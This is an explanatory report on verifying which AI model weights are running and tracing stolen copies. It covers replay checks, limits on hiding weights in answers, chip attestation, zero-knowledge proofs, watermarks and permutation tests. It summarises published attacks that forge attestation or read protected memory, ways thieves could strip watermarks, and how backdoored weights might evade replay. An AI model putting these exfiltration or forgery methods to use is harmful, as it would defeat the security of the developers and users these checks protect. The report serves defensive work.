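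The main result is that Token-DiFR detected models stored at four bits per weight instead of 16 with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, or a little over 200 English words. AUC measures how well the scores separate altered models from unaltered ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The researchers measured it at a false positive rate of 1%, because false accusations can be harmful.

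Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. On the two models with eight billion weights, the test needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a change in the numerical precision of the model's working memory of the conversation. Most tokens give no evidence of such a change. When the setup had minor errors, the provider's tokens often matched the trusted copy's more than 95% of the time.

Detection also depends on how much the honest machines vary. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, the test needed a few thousand tokens to detect four-bit storage, and the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. When the checker used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change.

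Karvonen and colleagues also found that, for the 30-billion-weight model, one widely used program running the correct weights diverged from their reference about as much as the reduced-precision setup did. They left that program out of their main set of honest runs, which was a judgement about which differences to tolerate. A court would want to know who made that judgement. If Halden accepts many kinds of hardware and software as honest, it will wrongly flag fewer machines but miss more alterations.

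The experiments did not include a model fine-tuned to misbehave. Bin Adil and Aamir's measurements show that fine-tuning can change the weights less than rounding does, so a test that detects four-bit storage may still miss a small, targeted change. A replay can also miss a backdoor if none of the sampled questions contains its trigger, though the altered weights may shift ordinary answers enough for a long test to detect.

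For faster results, the provider can send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, detected four-bit storage from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999, and does not require a shared seed. But it shows only that the right model could have processed the text. A dishonest provider could write the text by other means, run it through the right model and send a correct record. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with Token-DiFR where the stakes are highest.

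Both methods need a trusted copy of the weights. A company can use them to check its own servers, and a customer can use them to check a provider of an openly released model, but a customer of a closed model cannot use either. For open models, the customer can set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling, so no seed is needed. This check catches honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a different one at other temperatures.

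### Limiting what answers can carry

Rinberg and colleagues use replay to catch an attacker who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers sent to an accomplice. Hidden data must affect which tokens the machine sends, so the fewer tokens a replay would accept, the less data the attacker can hide in them.

There is a provable limit on how much information an answer can convey. Suppose the checker accepts an answer only if an honest machine with the same question and seed would produce it with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 1,024 answers can pass. Choosing one of them conveys at most ten bits, whatever the code. A stricter threshold lowers the limit but also rejects more honest answers.

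The same reasoning gives a limit for each token. The checker puts each token into one of three classes:

| Class | When a token belongs to it | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | An honest machine could plausibly have chosen it with this seed | log₂ of the number of plausible tokens |
| Suspicious | It is implausible with this seed, but among the model's eight highest-scoring tokens | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
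| Dangerous | It is implausible and outside the top eight | log₂ of the whole vocabulary, about 16 bits |

If only one token is plausible, a safe token carries no information, because log₂ 1 is zero. Imagine a 1,000-token answer in which 976 positions allow one plausible token, 20 allow two, and four tokens are suspicious. If each suspicious token carries up to 3 bits, the answer could carry at most 20 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 32 bits. Without checks, it could carry about 16,000 bits, so the checks leave the attacker about 0.2% of that capacity.

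Rinberg and colleagues measured how much capacity would remain in four models with three to 30 billion weights: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. They then varied the thresholds and kept only settings that classed fewer than 0.5% of tokens as suspicious. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the remaining capacity was below 0.5%, which would slow an attacker more than 200-fold, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The results were slightly worse with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

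The paper gives two different false positive rates for this result. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or one token in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000. The lower rate is more likely because the graphs show false positives as a percentage of legitimate tokens, but the results aren't conclusive. At the higher rate, a legitimate 500-token answer would produce five false alarms on average, while at the lower rate only about one such answer in 20 would produce any.

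Rinberg and colleagues generated honest answers, with no attacker involved, and calculated the most information that anyone could have hidden in them. This limit covers methods that nobody has thought of yet, and a real attacker might achieve much less. But the limit depends on the prompts, and the accomplice can raise it by choosing prompts for which many tokens are plausible. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know by how much.

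Halden's two-terabyte model would take two days to send at a terabyte a day, and more than 400 days under the limit. If the attacker first rounded the weights to shrink the model to 500 gigabytes, sending it would take a little over 100 days under the limit, instead of half a day. That would give Halden about three months to catch him, but the model might still be valuable by then.

### What the replay has to trust

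Replay is faster than producing the answers because the trusted copy can process a whole answer at once instead of writing it token by token. Rinberg and colleagues say it is typically three to ten times faster. The custodian can also reduce the work by checking only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If the custodian needs 100 such answers to be confident of an attack, the sample must be 12,460 for the same 99% chance of finding them.

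The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The checking machine runs the right code and does not itself leak the weights.
- The log contains every question, answer and seed exactly as sent or received.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which answers the custodian will check.
- Every outgoing message answers an incoming one, and the attacker has no other way out, such as the timing of messages.
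- The attacker cannot choose or influence the random numbers.

The main threat model in Rinberg and colleagues' paper lets outside users choose the random seed, but an appendix rules this out. It is safer to follow the appendix, because anyone who can choose seeds can use that choice to send information, and every token will still match on replay.

The two uses of replay conflict over who should set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers set it, so that customers can check for a substituted model. A company worried about theft should refuse. As a compromise, a trusted device could pick the seed and disclose it with the answer. Rinberg and colleagues prove their basic limit even for an accomplice who knows the seed, but their tighter limits require the seed to stay secret.

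Neither team tested replay with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which gives an attacker more choice and makes the replay harder to interpret. Both teams propose ways to extend their methods to speculative decoding.

Replay detects hidden data only after it has left, unless the company holds each answer until the check is complete. If Halden's replay flags an unusual number of answers, the cause could equally be a software fault or a theft. Halden can group the flagged answers by machine and by customer account. If they all came from one server, Halden can isolate it and compare its software and memory with those of a clean server. If they all went to one account, its holder may be the accomplice, or a customer whose unusual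 questions set off false alarms.

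## Having hardware or a mathematical proof vouch for the weights

A customer of a closed model cannot rerun the model to check its answers, because the owner will not share the weights. A regulator reading Halden's logs and hashes also has to trust Halden, which produced them all. Hardware attestation or a mathematical proof could give both the customer and the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the custodian.

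### How a chip signs for what a machine has loaded

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The main versions in data centres, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, so Halden could rent servers from a cloud company whose administrators could not read the weights.

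Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer puts a different secret into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from the secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Nobody, including the chip's owner, should be able to read the private key.

When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. It adds each hash, called a measurement, to a running value that software can extend but not set back:

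new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement).

Suppose the machine loads its firmware F, an operating system S and a program P that runs the model. The value starts at zero and goes through three steps:

M₁ = Hash(0 ‖ Hash(F))
M₂ = Hash(M₁ ‖ Hash(S))
M₃ = Hash(M₂ ‖ Hash(P))

This is the hash chain of a tamper-evident log, applied to software. If an attacker replaces S with a malicious version, M₂ and M₃ both change. The malicious version cannot prevent this, because the machine hashes it before running it. It can add further measurements afterwards, but finding one that restores the original M₃ is infeasible.

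An outside verifier then sends the machine a nonce, a random number that the verifier has not used before. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, writes the chip's reply as

A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp),

where M is the final measurement. Without the nonce, Halden could save a valid reply in January and hand it over in March, when the machine was running something else.

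The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the nonce is correct, and compares M with the value for the approved software, which can be kept in a public log. A match is evidence of which software the machine started with. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, notes that it doesn't show the software is any good, so someone still has to inspect the program that was hashed.

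### Tying the weights to the signature

So far the measurement covers only software. To include the weights, P can hash every weight file as it loads, compare the hashes with Halden's signed manifest, and add the manifest as one more measurement:

M₄ = Hash(M₃ ‖ Hash(manifest)).

Alternatively, Halden can write the manifest's hash into P and have P refuse to load anything else, so that M₃ already determines the weights. Bicakci's design lets the measurement cover either the weights or a checkable pointer to an encrypted copy. With a manifest or a pointer, the chip certifies the program that checks the weights but does not examine the weights itself. If P has a flaw that makes it skip a file, the chip will sign a valid report for the wrong model.

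Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using TEEs to show that the model an evaluator tested is the one the developer deployed. A regulator could test Halden's model inside a TEE in May and record the hash of its weights. In June, a hospital that uses the model could get a signed report from the machine serving it and check that it contains the same hash, and neither the regulator nor the hospital would need to see the weights.

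Large models run mainly on GPUs, which are outside the CPU's protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how to extend that protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own signed report. The machine encrypts the connection between CPU and GPU, and any connections among GPUs. The GPU releases the session keys only after the reports pass their checks. A remote verifier receives Intel's report on the virtual machine and NVIDIA's report on the GPU. The protection covers the weights from the CPU's memory to the GPU's.

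The combination works only if the two reports describe the same computer. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes that the virtual machine does not trust the GPU until it has checked the GPU's report. It does not cover physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another.

### Five checks on one evaluation

Bicakci applies all this to a public agency that uses a language model to help its reviewers score grant proposals. The agency keeps the model and scoring criteria secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. A rejected applicant may still want proof that the approved model was run on the proposal as submitted.

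Suppose the model gives a proposal 62 points out of 100 and the applicant appeals. When the proposal arrived, the agency's system hashed the file, removed hidden text and other invisible material, and hashed the cleaned version. Inside the TEE, the model scored the cleaned version, and the system hashed the complete input and the output. It signed the whole bundle with a key that it created for this session and that the chip's report certifies. An auditor who receives the bundle makes five checks:

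1. The signature on the chip's report leads back to the manufacturer. A report from a simulated chip fails here.
2. The measurement matches the approved model, criteria and instructions. If the agency switched to a cheaper model, this check fails.
3. The hash of the output matches the output in the bundle. If an official later changed 62 to 58, the two differ.
4. The hash of the original file matches the file in the agency's submission system. This reveals whether the agency scored an earlier draft by mistake.
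5. The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and is older than the dispute. If the agency reran the scoring after the appeal, it is not.

If the bundle passes, the auditor has good evidence that the approved model gave this proposal 62 points. The fourth check covers only the file as the applicant sent it, so the auditor should also repeat the cleaning and compare the hash of the cleaned file. The agency could also have scored the proposal five times and kept the bundle it liked best, which the auditor could detect only with a complete log of every run. Bicakci stresses that attestation cannot make a score fair or scientifically correct. He would prefer an independent body to maintain the list of approved values, because an agency that controls the list has a conflict of interest.

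A customer on a live connection can verify a genuine machine and then send its data to a compromised one, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden and covered in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The hospital might therefore check a sound server and send its patients' data to a different one. Signing each answer inside the TEE, as Bicakci proposes, ties the answer to the machine that produced it but does not stop the data from reaching the wrong machine.

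### A valid signature cannot rule out another copy

Attestation can show which weights a machine loaded, but it cannot show that no copy exists elsewhere. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that anyone who holds a checkpoint can replicate it indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. Even if all 50 of Halden's servers pass attestation, a thief can run a stolen copy on an ordinary computer that signs no reports. If he uses a computer with a TEE, the chip will sign a genuine report containing the same hash as Halden's, because the weights are the same.

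Attestation can make copying harder, though. Halden can encrypt the weight files and keep the key on a separate server, which releases it only to a machine whose report passes every check. Someone who steals the encrypted files cannot use them without the key. Investigators can also use the key server's log to identify every machine that received the key. This scheme does not protect checkpoints that Halden saved before it began encrypting them, or stop an attacker who uses a flaw in P to send weights out through ordinary answers.

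If a signed report unlocks the weights, a thief could steal them by forging one. The key server would send the key to the thief's machine and log it as an ordinary release to an approved server.

### Attacks on the hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed such a forgery in October 2025. As they describe in *TEE.fail* (2026), they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and watched the encrypted traffic. The attack also requires control of the operating system, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says it takes three minutes. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000, largely from second-hand parts.

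The hardware failed to keep its protected memory secret. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending TEEs against physical attacks, attributes this mainly to current TEEs encrypting the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, which lets an observer recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. From such repetitions, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key behind an Intel server's attestation reports, although Intel's status check rated the server as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for any software on any machine, even an unprotected one. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own and ran GPU programs unprotected while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

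Neither manufacturer promised a fix. Intel's public notice on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that the company's protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason and announces no plans for a fix. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

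In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a second attack on current servers. It broke a different guarantee, called freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it. The attack uses a device with $159 worth of parts to discard chosen writes. If a program changes a stored number from 5 to 8 and the device discards the change, the processor still reads 5 and accepts it, because the old value decrypts correctly.

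On Intel's TDX, this allowed two attacks relevant to model weights. In the first, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report for it, so they didn't need to steal a key. In the second, they switched another user's protected machine into a debugging mode, copied its memory unencrypted, and restored the original data. The victim's attestation status did not change, so a thief could copy Halden's weights from a server that kept passing every check. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the second attack worked only in TDX's default mode. The first also worked in the stricter mode.

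SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's system as more limited. Both companies acknowledged the findings and said the attack was outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

Other recent attacks on AMD's system need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers one that a team at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A dishonest cloud host could prevent the chip from setting up the table that controls access to memory, while the chip still reported success. The host could then read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time the researchers tried it. AMD treated this one as a flaw in its product and issued firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) described another attack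 that left the same protections uninitialised and also produced forged reports that passed as valid.

A verifier can normally respond to such flaws by rejecting machines with old firmware. AMD supports this by giving each firmware version its own signing key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates an attack that undermines this defence on the first processors to offer SEV-SNP. The attack uses outdated firmware to extract the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. Anyone with the seed can compute the key for a newer version and pass off an outdated machine as updated.

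### Attestation depends on who can open the server

The value of a signed report depends on whom the verifier suspects. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's design treats the company that runs the hypervisor as untrusted but assumes that the company that houses the hardware won't attack it physically. In today's cloud, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware.

That assumption is reasonable if Halden is worried about a remote intruder or a curious administrator, who could not easily fit a device inside a guarded server. According to *TEE Anchor*, machines in well-guarded data centres also resist physical attacks better. The software-only attacks matter more here, and Halden can reduce the risk by installing updates promptly.

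A regulator is in a weaker position if it suspects Halden itself, because Halden's staff can open the company's servers whenever they like. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. Attestation is therefore least reliable when an outsider does not want to trust the custodian, which is the case its supporters care about most.

One remedy is to have someone else look after the hardware. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines. The regulator then has to trust that organisation, which is an improvement if it is independent of Halden, but not if Halden owns the building where the machines are kept.

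Better hardware may eventually reduce this dependence. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes AMD chips with a protective layer that senses physical attacks and stops a damaged chip from starting. These chips are made for specialised uses such as defence and industrial systems, not for running large language models. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that the chips are not tamper-proof.

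### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Halden could use one to prove that an answer came from running particular weights on the hospital's question, while keeping the weights secret. The proof doesn't depend on a chip, so it is valid even if someone has opened the server.

Halden first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, so most of the proof concerns these multiplications. A checker can verify a multiplication without redoing it. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and Halden claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), when the last number should be 50.

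The checker picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If r is (1, 1), B × r is (11, 15), and multiplying that by A gives (41, 93). But C × r gives (41, 94), so the claim is false. If r had been (1, 0), both sides would have given (19, 43) and the checker would have missed the error. Checkers therefore choose the numbers from an enormous range, which makes missing an error extremely unlikely. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

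This check requires the checker to see all the numbers. In a zero-knowledge proof, Halden instead answers random challenges about the numbers it has committed to, and adds random masking so that its answers reveal nothing else about them. The proof can be quick to check, but Halden needs a long time to produce it because it has to encode every step of the model's calculation in a form that can be challenged. Most proof systems also work with whole numbers, whereas GPUs use rounded fractions, so Halden would have to convert the model's arithmetic first.

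In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models about the size of LLaMA-2. Halden would need more than eight hours to prove a 300-token answer at 100 seconds per token, and about three and a half days at 1,000 seconds. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights, and he expected these proofs to become practical in the medium to long term.

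Halden could lower the bill by proving only a few answers, which the hospital selects at random after receiving them. These spot checks would deter Halden from regularly substituting a cheaper model, though they might miss a single altered answer. Even a proof of every answer would still succeed, as a hash check would, if the committed weights already contained a backdoor.

### Proving how training produced the weights

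A hash or commitment can be used to check that weights have not changed, but it does not show where they came from. A proof of training is meant to show their origin. The developer saves checkpoints at intervals, along with the data, settings and random seeds for the steps in between. A verifier chooses two neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one. The verifier also confirms that the run began with random weights and not with somebody else's model.

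This could help in Halden's dispute with its rival Corvin, whose model closely resembles Halden's. Halden can produce a training record that leads from random initial weights to its finished weights. If Corvin fine-tuned a stolen copy, an accurate record of its training would begin with Halden's model. To claim the model as its own work, Corvin would have to fabricate a record of the earlier training.

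Suppose each company submits a record of 100,000 training steps, divided into 100 segments by a checkpoint after every 1,000 steps. If the verifier reruns ten segments, the check costs about a tenth as much as the original training. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, so checking a run of that size would cost nearly $8 million.

Corvin's simplest forgery has one false segment, in which the weights jump from its own partly trained model to the stolen one. If the verifier reruns ten segments chosen at random, there is only a 10% chance that they include the false one. But the jump would be unusually large, so the verifier should also rerun the segments in which the weights changed most. Corvin could make the jump less obvious by spreading it over 20 segments, but then ten random segments would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

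As with replayed answers, rounding may prevent an exact match, and the small differences can grow over a thousand training steps. The verifier has to tolerate these differences, which also makes forgery easier. Shorter segments limit how much the differences grow, but require the developer to store more checkpoints.

Rerunning the training on poisoned data will reproduce the backdoor. But the record identifies the data, so investigators can search that data for the malicious documents.

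The verifier needs access to the weights and the data, which developers are reluctant to give. Scher and Thiergart discuss partial reruns as a way for governments to check what other countries' AI chips have been doing. They would do the reruns in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". A zero-knowledge proof of the training would avoid disclosure, but producing one is currently far too slow. Even if proving a training token took no longer than proving an output token, a single prover taking 100 seconds per token would need more than three million years for a trillion tokens.

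### Taking snapshots of a chip's memory

Scher and Thiergart describe hardware that could inspect an AI chip while it works, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Ordinary attestation, by contrast, records what a machine loaded at the start, and a rerun examines what it did months ago. In a FlexHEG, a secure processor attached to the AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory, which a verifier can compare with the work the owner has declared. The processor can also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if it detects tampering.

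If Halden declared that a chip was serving the model the regulator had tested, a snapshot could reveal that someone had altered the weights after loading. A thief's computer without such a processor would produce no snapshots, so this method cannot find a private copy either. That would change only if governments also tracked AI chips from the factory onwards and required the processor on each one. Scher and Thiergart discuss such tracking.

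Scher and Thiergart assessed the feasibility of these methods in November 2024, on the assumption that well-resourced governments would try to defeat them:

| Method | Assessment by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|
| TEEs that confirm an evaluator tested the deployed model | Minimal versions likely to be available soon, but existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states |
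| Rerunning part of a declared workload | Requires computing facilities that all parties trust, which are difficult to establish |
| Secure processors that save memory snapshots | One version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips |

The attacks of 2025 and 2026 support Scher and Thiergart's doubts about existing hardware, and show that even hobbyists can afford some of the equipment needed to attack it. They expected the great majority of the methods they reviewed to need years of research and development. Until those methods are ready, they argue, inspectors who enter a data centre and examine the machines can often substitute for them.

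## Finding the evidence in the suspect model itself

Logs, attestation and inspections cannot find a copy that a thief runs in secret on his own computers. But he has to keep the weights, because the copy is useless without them. If the weights contain a pattern that no independently trained model would share, Halden can recognise its model even after the thief has erased every record of the theft.

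Halden can look for evidence in a suspect model only once the model turns up, and the tests it can use depend on how much of the model it can see. If Corvin publishes its model for download, Halden can examine the weights directly, checking them for watermarks and testing how they are arranged. If Corvin only runs a chat service, Halden is limited to tests that work from the model's answers, perhaps with their probabilities.

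### Hiding a message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, believed they were the first to put a watermark in a neural network. They worked with a network that recognises images. The owner chooses a message of T bits and a secret key, which is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight w by the matching number X in row j and adds up the results:

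bit j = 1 if Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … + Xⱼₘwₘ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a layer has three weights, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1. If the first row of the key is 1, −1 and 2, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the first bit is 1. If the second row is −1, 1 and 1, the sum is −0.5, so the second bit is 0.

Any set of weights gives some string of bits, so the owner has to make the weights give the chosen one. Uchida and colleagues did this during training by adding a penalty:

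total error = ordinary error + λ × message error.

The message error is large when the sums have the wrong signs, and λ sets how heavily that error counts in training. Training then favours weights that both recognise images and carry the message. Many different settings of a large network's weights work about equally well, so adding the message has little effect on accuracy. The marked network misclassified 7.97% of test images and the unmarked one 8.04%. When the researchers instead adjusted the weights of a finished network without retraining it on images, they could embed every bit correctly only by letting the error rate rise to 10.57%.

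The researchers stored 256 bits in a layer that provided 576 numbers to carry them. All 256 bits survived both further training and, in a separate test, setting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. At 80%, two bits were wrong. They did not test rounding, which they considered less damaging than this pruning.

An unmarked network got 53% of the bits wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A random key gives this result because each of its rows is equally likely to produce a positive or a negative sum, whatever the model's weights, provided that nobody used the key in making the model. Such a model has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching all 256 bits, even if its developer used the same training data as the owner. This calculation doesn't hold if the owner picks the key after seeing the suspect model, because a suitable key can extract almost any message from any model. Halden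 should therefore send a hash of its key and message to a witness before releasing anything, which also helps against forged claims of ownership.

### A mark that records where a copy was kept

A watermark can also carry information about the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a forensic watermark whose 128-bit payload gives the exact time and the origin of a copy, such as the data centre or server. That is ample space, because 32 bits can count the seconds for 136 years, which leaves 96 bits to identify the machine.

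The method spreads the payload over randomly chosen weights in one layer and changes each of them by a tiny amount,

γ = 6σ / √R,

where R is the number of chosen weights and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the layer's weights vary. Suppose R is a million and Halden reads a bit by adding up the weights with a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. The mark moves each weight by 0.006σ in the direction of its sign, which adds 6,000σ to the total. The original weights mostly cancel out and typically leave a total of about 1,000σ in either direction. The mark is six times larger than this background, although no single weight has moved by even 1% of σ.

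By the same arithmetic, rounding should do little harm. Storing the weights in four bits might move a typical weight by a tenth of σ, far more than the mark does. But these errors are unrelated to the secret signs, so over a million weights they would add only about 100σ of noise to a signal of 6,000σ.

Fine-tuning is less random because it pushes the weights in particular directions. Brown and colleagues estimate those directions from one batch of ordinary text and remove any part of the mark that lies along them. The calculation takes 0.1 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, once the weights and text are in memory. Halden could therefore put a new mark in a copy whenever a server starts, without retraining the model.

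Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on 1.2 million tokens at several learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). Fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong afterwards, and they report that an error-correcting code, similar to those that protect computer memory, then recovered the whole payload.

They name the code as BCH(511,447), which uses blocks of 511 bits, with 447 for data and 64 for checking. At this length, each error that the decoder is certain to repair takes nine check bits, so 64 are enough for seven errors. An error rate just under 3% could mean 15 wrong bits in a block, more than twice that limit. With the full block, recovery is guaranteed only up to an error rate of about 1.4%. The claim holds if the researchers shortened the code by leaving out the unused data bits, as is common. Each block would then have 192 bits, 128 for data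 and 64 for checking, and a rate below 3% would mean at most five errors. The paper does not mention shortening.

The experiment is also a mild test. Developers sometimes continue training a model on hundreds of billions of tokens, and Brown and colleagues did not test whether the mark survives a thief's deliberate attempts to remove it.

### Giving every copy its own mark

Uchida and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an owner could mark each recipient's copy differently to track it. Halden might do this for each of its 50 servers and every partner with early access. If Corvin's model contains server 17's mark, Halden knows to read that server's logs first.

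Because the marks give every copy a different hash, Halden needs a separate signed manifest for each one. When Halden replays a server's answers on a trusted copy, that copy should have the same mark as the server's copy, since different marks may cause small differences in the answers.

A more serious weakness appears when thieves obtain two copies. Subtracting one from the other cancels the model and leaves only the difference between the marks. The thieves can then average the copies. Suppose part of the mark on server 17 is 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 and the same part on server 32 is 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1. The copies agree on the first, fourth, fifth and seventh bits, which survive averaging at full strength. The other four cancel out, and Halden will read each as 0 or 1 at random.

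With 192-bit marks that look random, two copies differ in about 96 bits. After averaging, about half of those bits will be wrong for either server, and the code can correct only seven of these 48 or so errors. The decoder fails, but Halden can still compare the bits it reads with its list of all 50 marks. Servers 17 and 32 should each match about 144 of the 192 bits, while an uninvolved server should match about 96, give or take about seven. With nine averaged copies, each guilty server would match only about 122 bits, which is much closer to the range an innocent server could reach by chance.

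Collusion-resistant codes deal with this by choosing the marks so that any group of up to c copies, however the thieves combine them, still points to at least one member of the group and very rarely to anyone else. They rely on the fact that thieves who compare copies can't see the places where all their copies agree. The price is length. The best-known design, which the mathematician Gábor Tardos published in 2003, needs about

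100 × c² × ln(1/ε) bits,

where ε is the acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. If Halden wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing any innocent server among its 50, ε is 1 in 50,000 and the logarithm is about 11. The mark then needs 4,400 bits to withstand two combined copies, 9,900 for three and 110,000 for ten. Later designs are several times shorter, but the length still grows with the square of the number of copies.

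A 9,900-bit mark is about 52 times as long as the 192-bit one. To keep every bit equally readable, Halden would have to use 52 times as many weights, or change each weight about seven times as much and risk making the model worse. The longer mark makes sense for copies that go to dozens of outside partners who might compare them. An intruder on a single server has only one copy, and the short mark is enough to trace it.

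### The marked model that leaked

At least one developer has watermarked a model that later leaked. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked Miqu and described the file as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model (Dataconomy, 2024). Quantising a model means rounding its weights. The Decoder reports that the leak appeared on the message board 4chan and that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2.

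Mensch's remark confirms that the copy had a watermark, but not that Mistral used the watermark to identify the customer. Mistral could have identified the customer from its delivery records, or the employee may have confessed. The remark also does not establish whether each customer's copy had a different mark. If they all had the same one, the watermark could have proved only that the model was Mistral's.

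### Evidence in the order of the hidden units

An owner who never planted a mark can use a feature that every trained model has, the order of its hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and each unit combines the layer's inputs using its own weights and passes the result on. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether two models started from separate random weights. (This is a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who devised the ranking test for providers' answers.)

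The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. If Halden swaps two units in a layer, along with all their connections, the model gives the same answers. Before training, the program fills every unit with random numbers drawn in the same way, and the usual training methods treat all positions alike. If the random numbers for units 1 and 2 had been swapped, training would have produced the same finished model with those two units swapped.

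Every order was therefore equally likely, so an independently trained model would match Halden's order more closely than the others only by chance. A copy starts with Halden's order and keeps it through fine-tuning, which changes the values in each unit but not the unit's position.

Suppose a layer of Halden's model has three hidden units with one weight each: 5, 1 and 3. The same layer of Corvin's model has 4.8, 1.1 and 3.2. Halden subtracts the weights position by position, squares the differences and adds them up, then does the same for every other order of its own units:

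| Order of Halden's units | Sum of squared differences from Corvin's |
|---|---|
| 5, 1, 3 (the actual order) | 0.09 |
| 3, 1, 5 | 6.49 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 8.49 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 21.29 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 23.29 |
| 1, 5, 3 | 29.69 |

The actual order fits best. If Corvin's model were independent, each of the six orders would have been equally likely to fit best, so the p-value is 1/6. That is weak evidence, but even ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a real layer has thousands of units, so the same test can give a much smaller p-value.

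No program can try every order of a real layer, so it tries a random selection. With T shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that fit at least as well as the actual order) / (T + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

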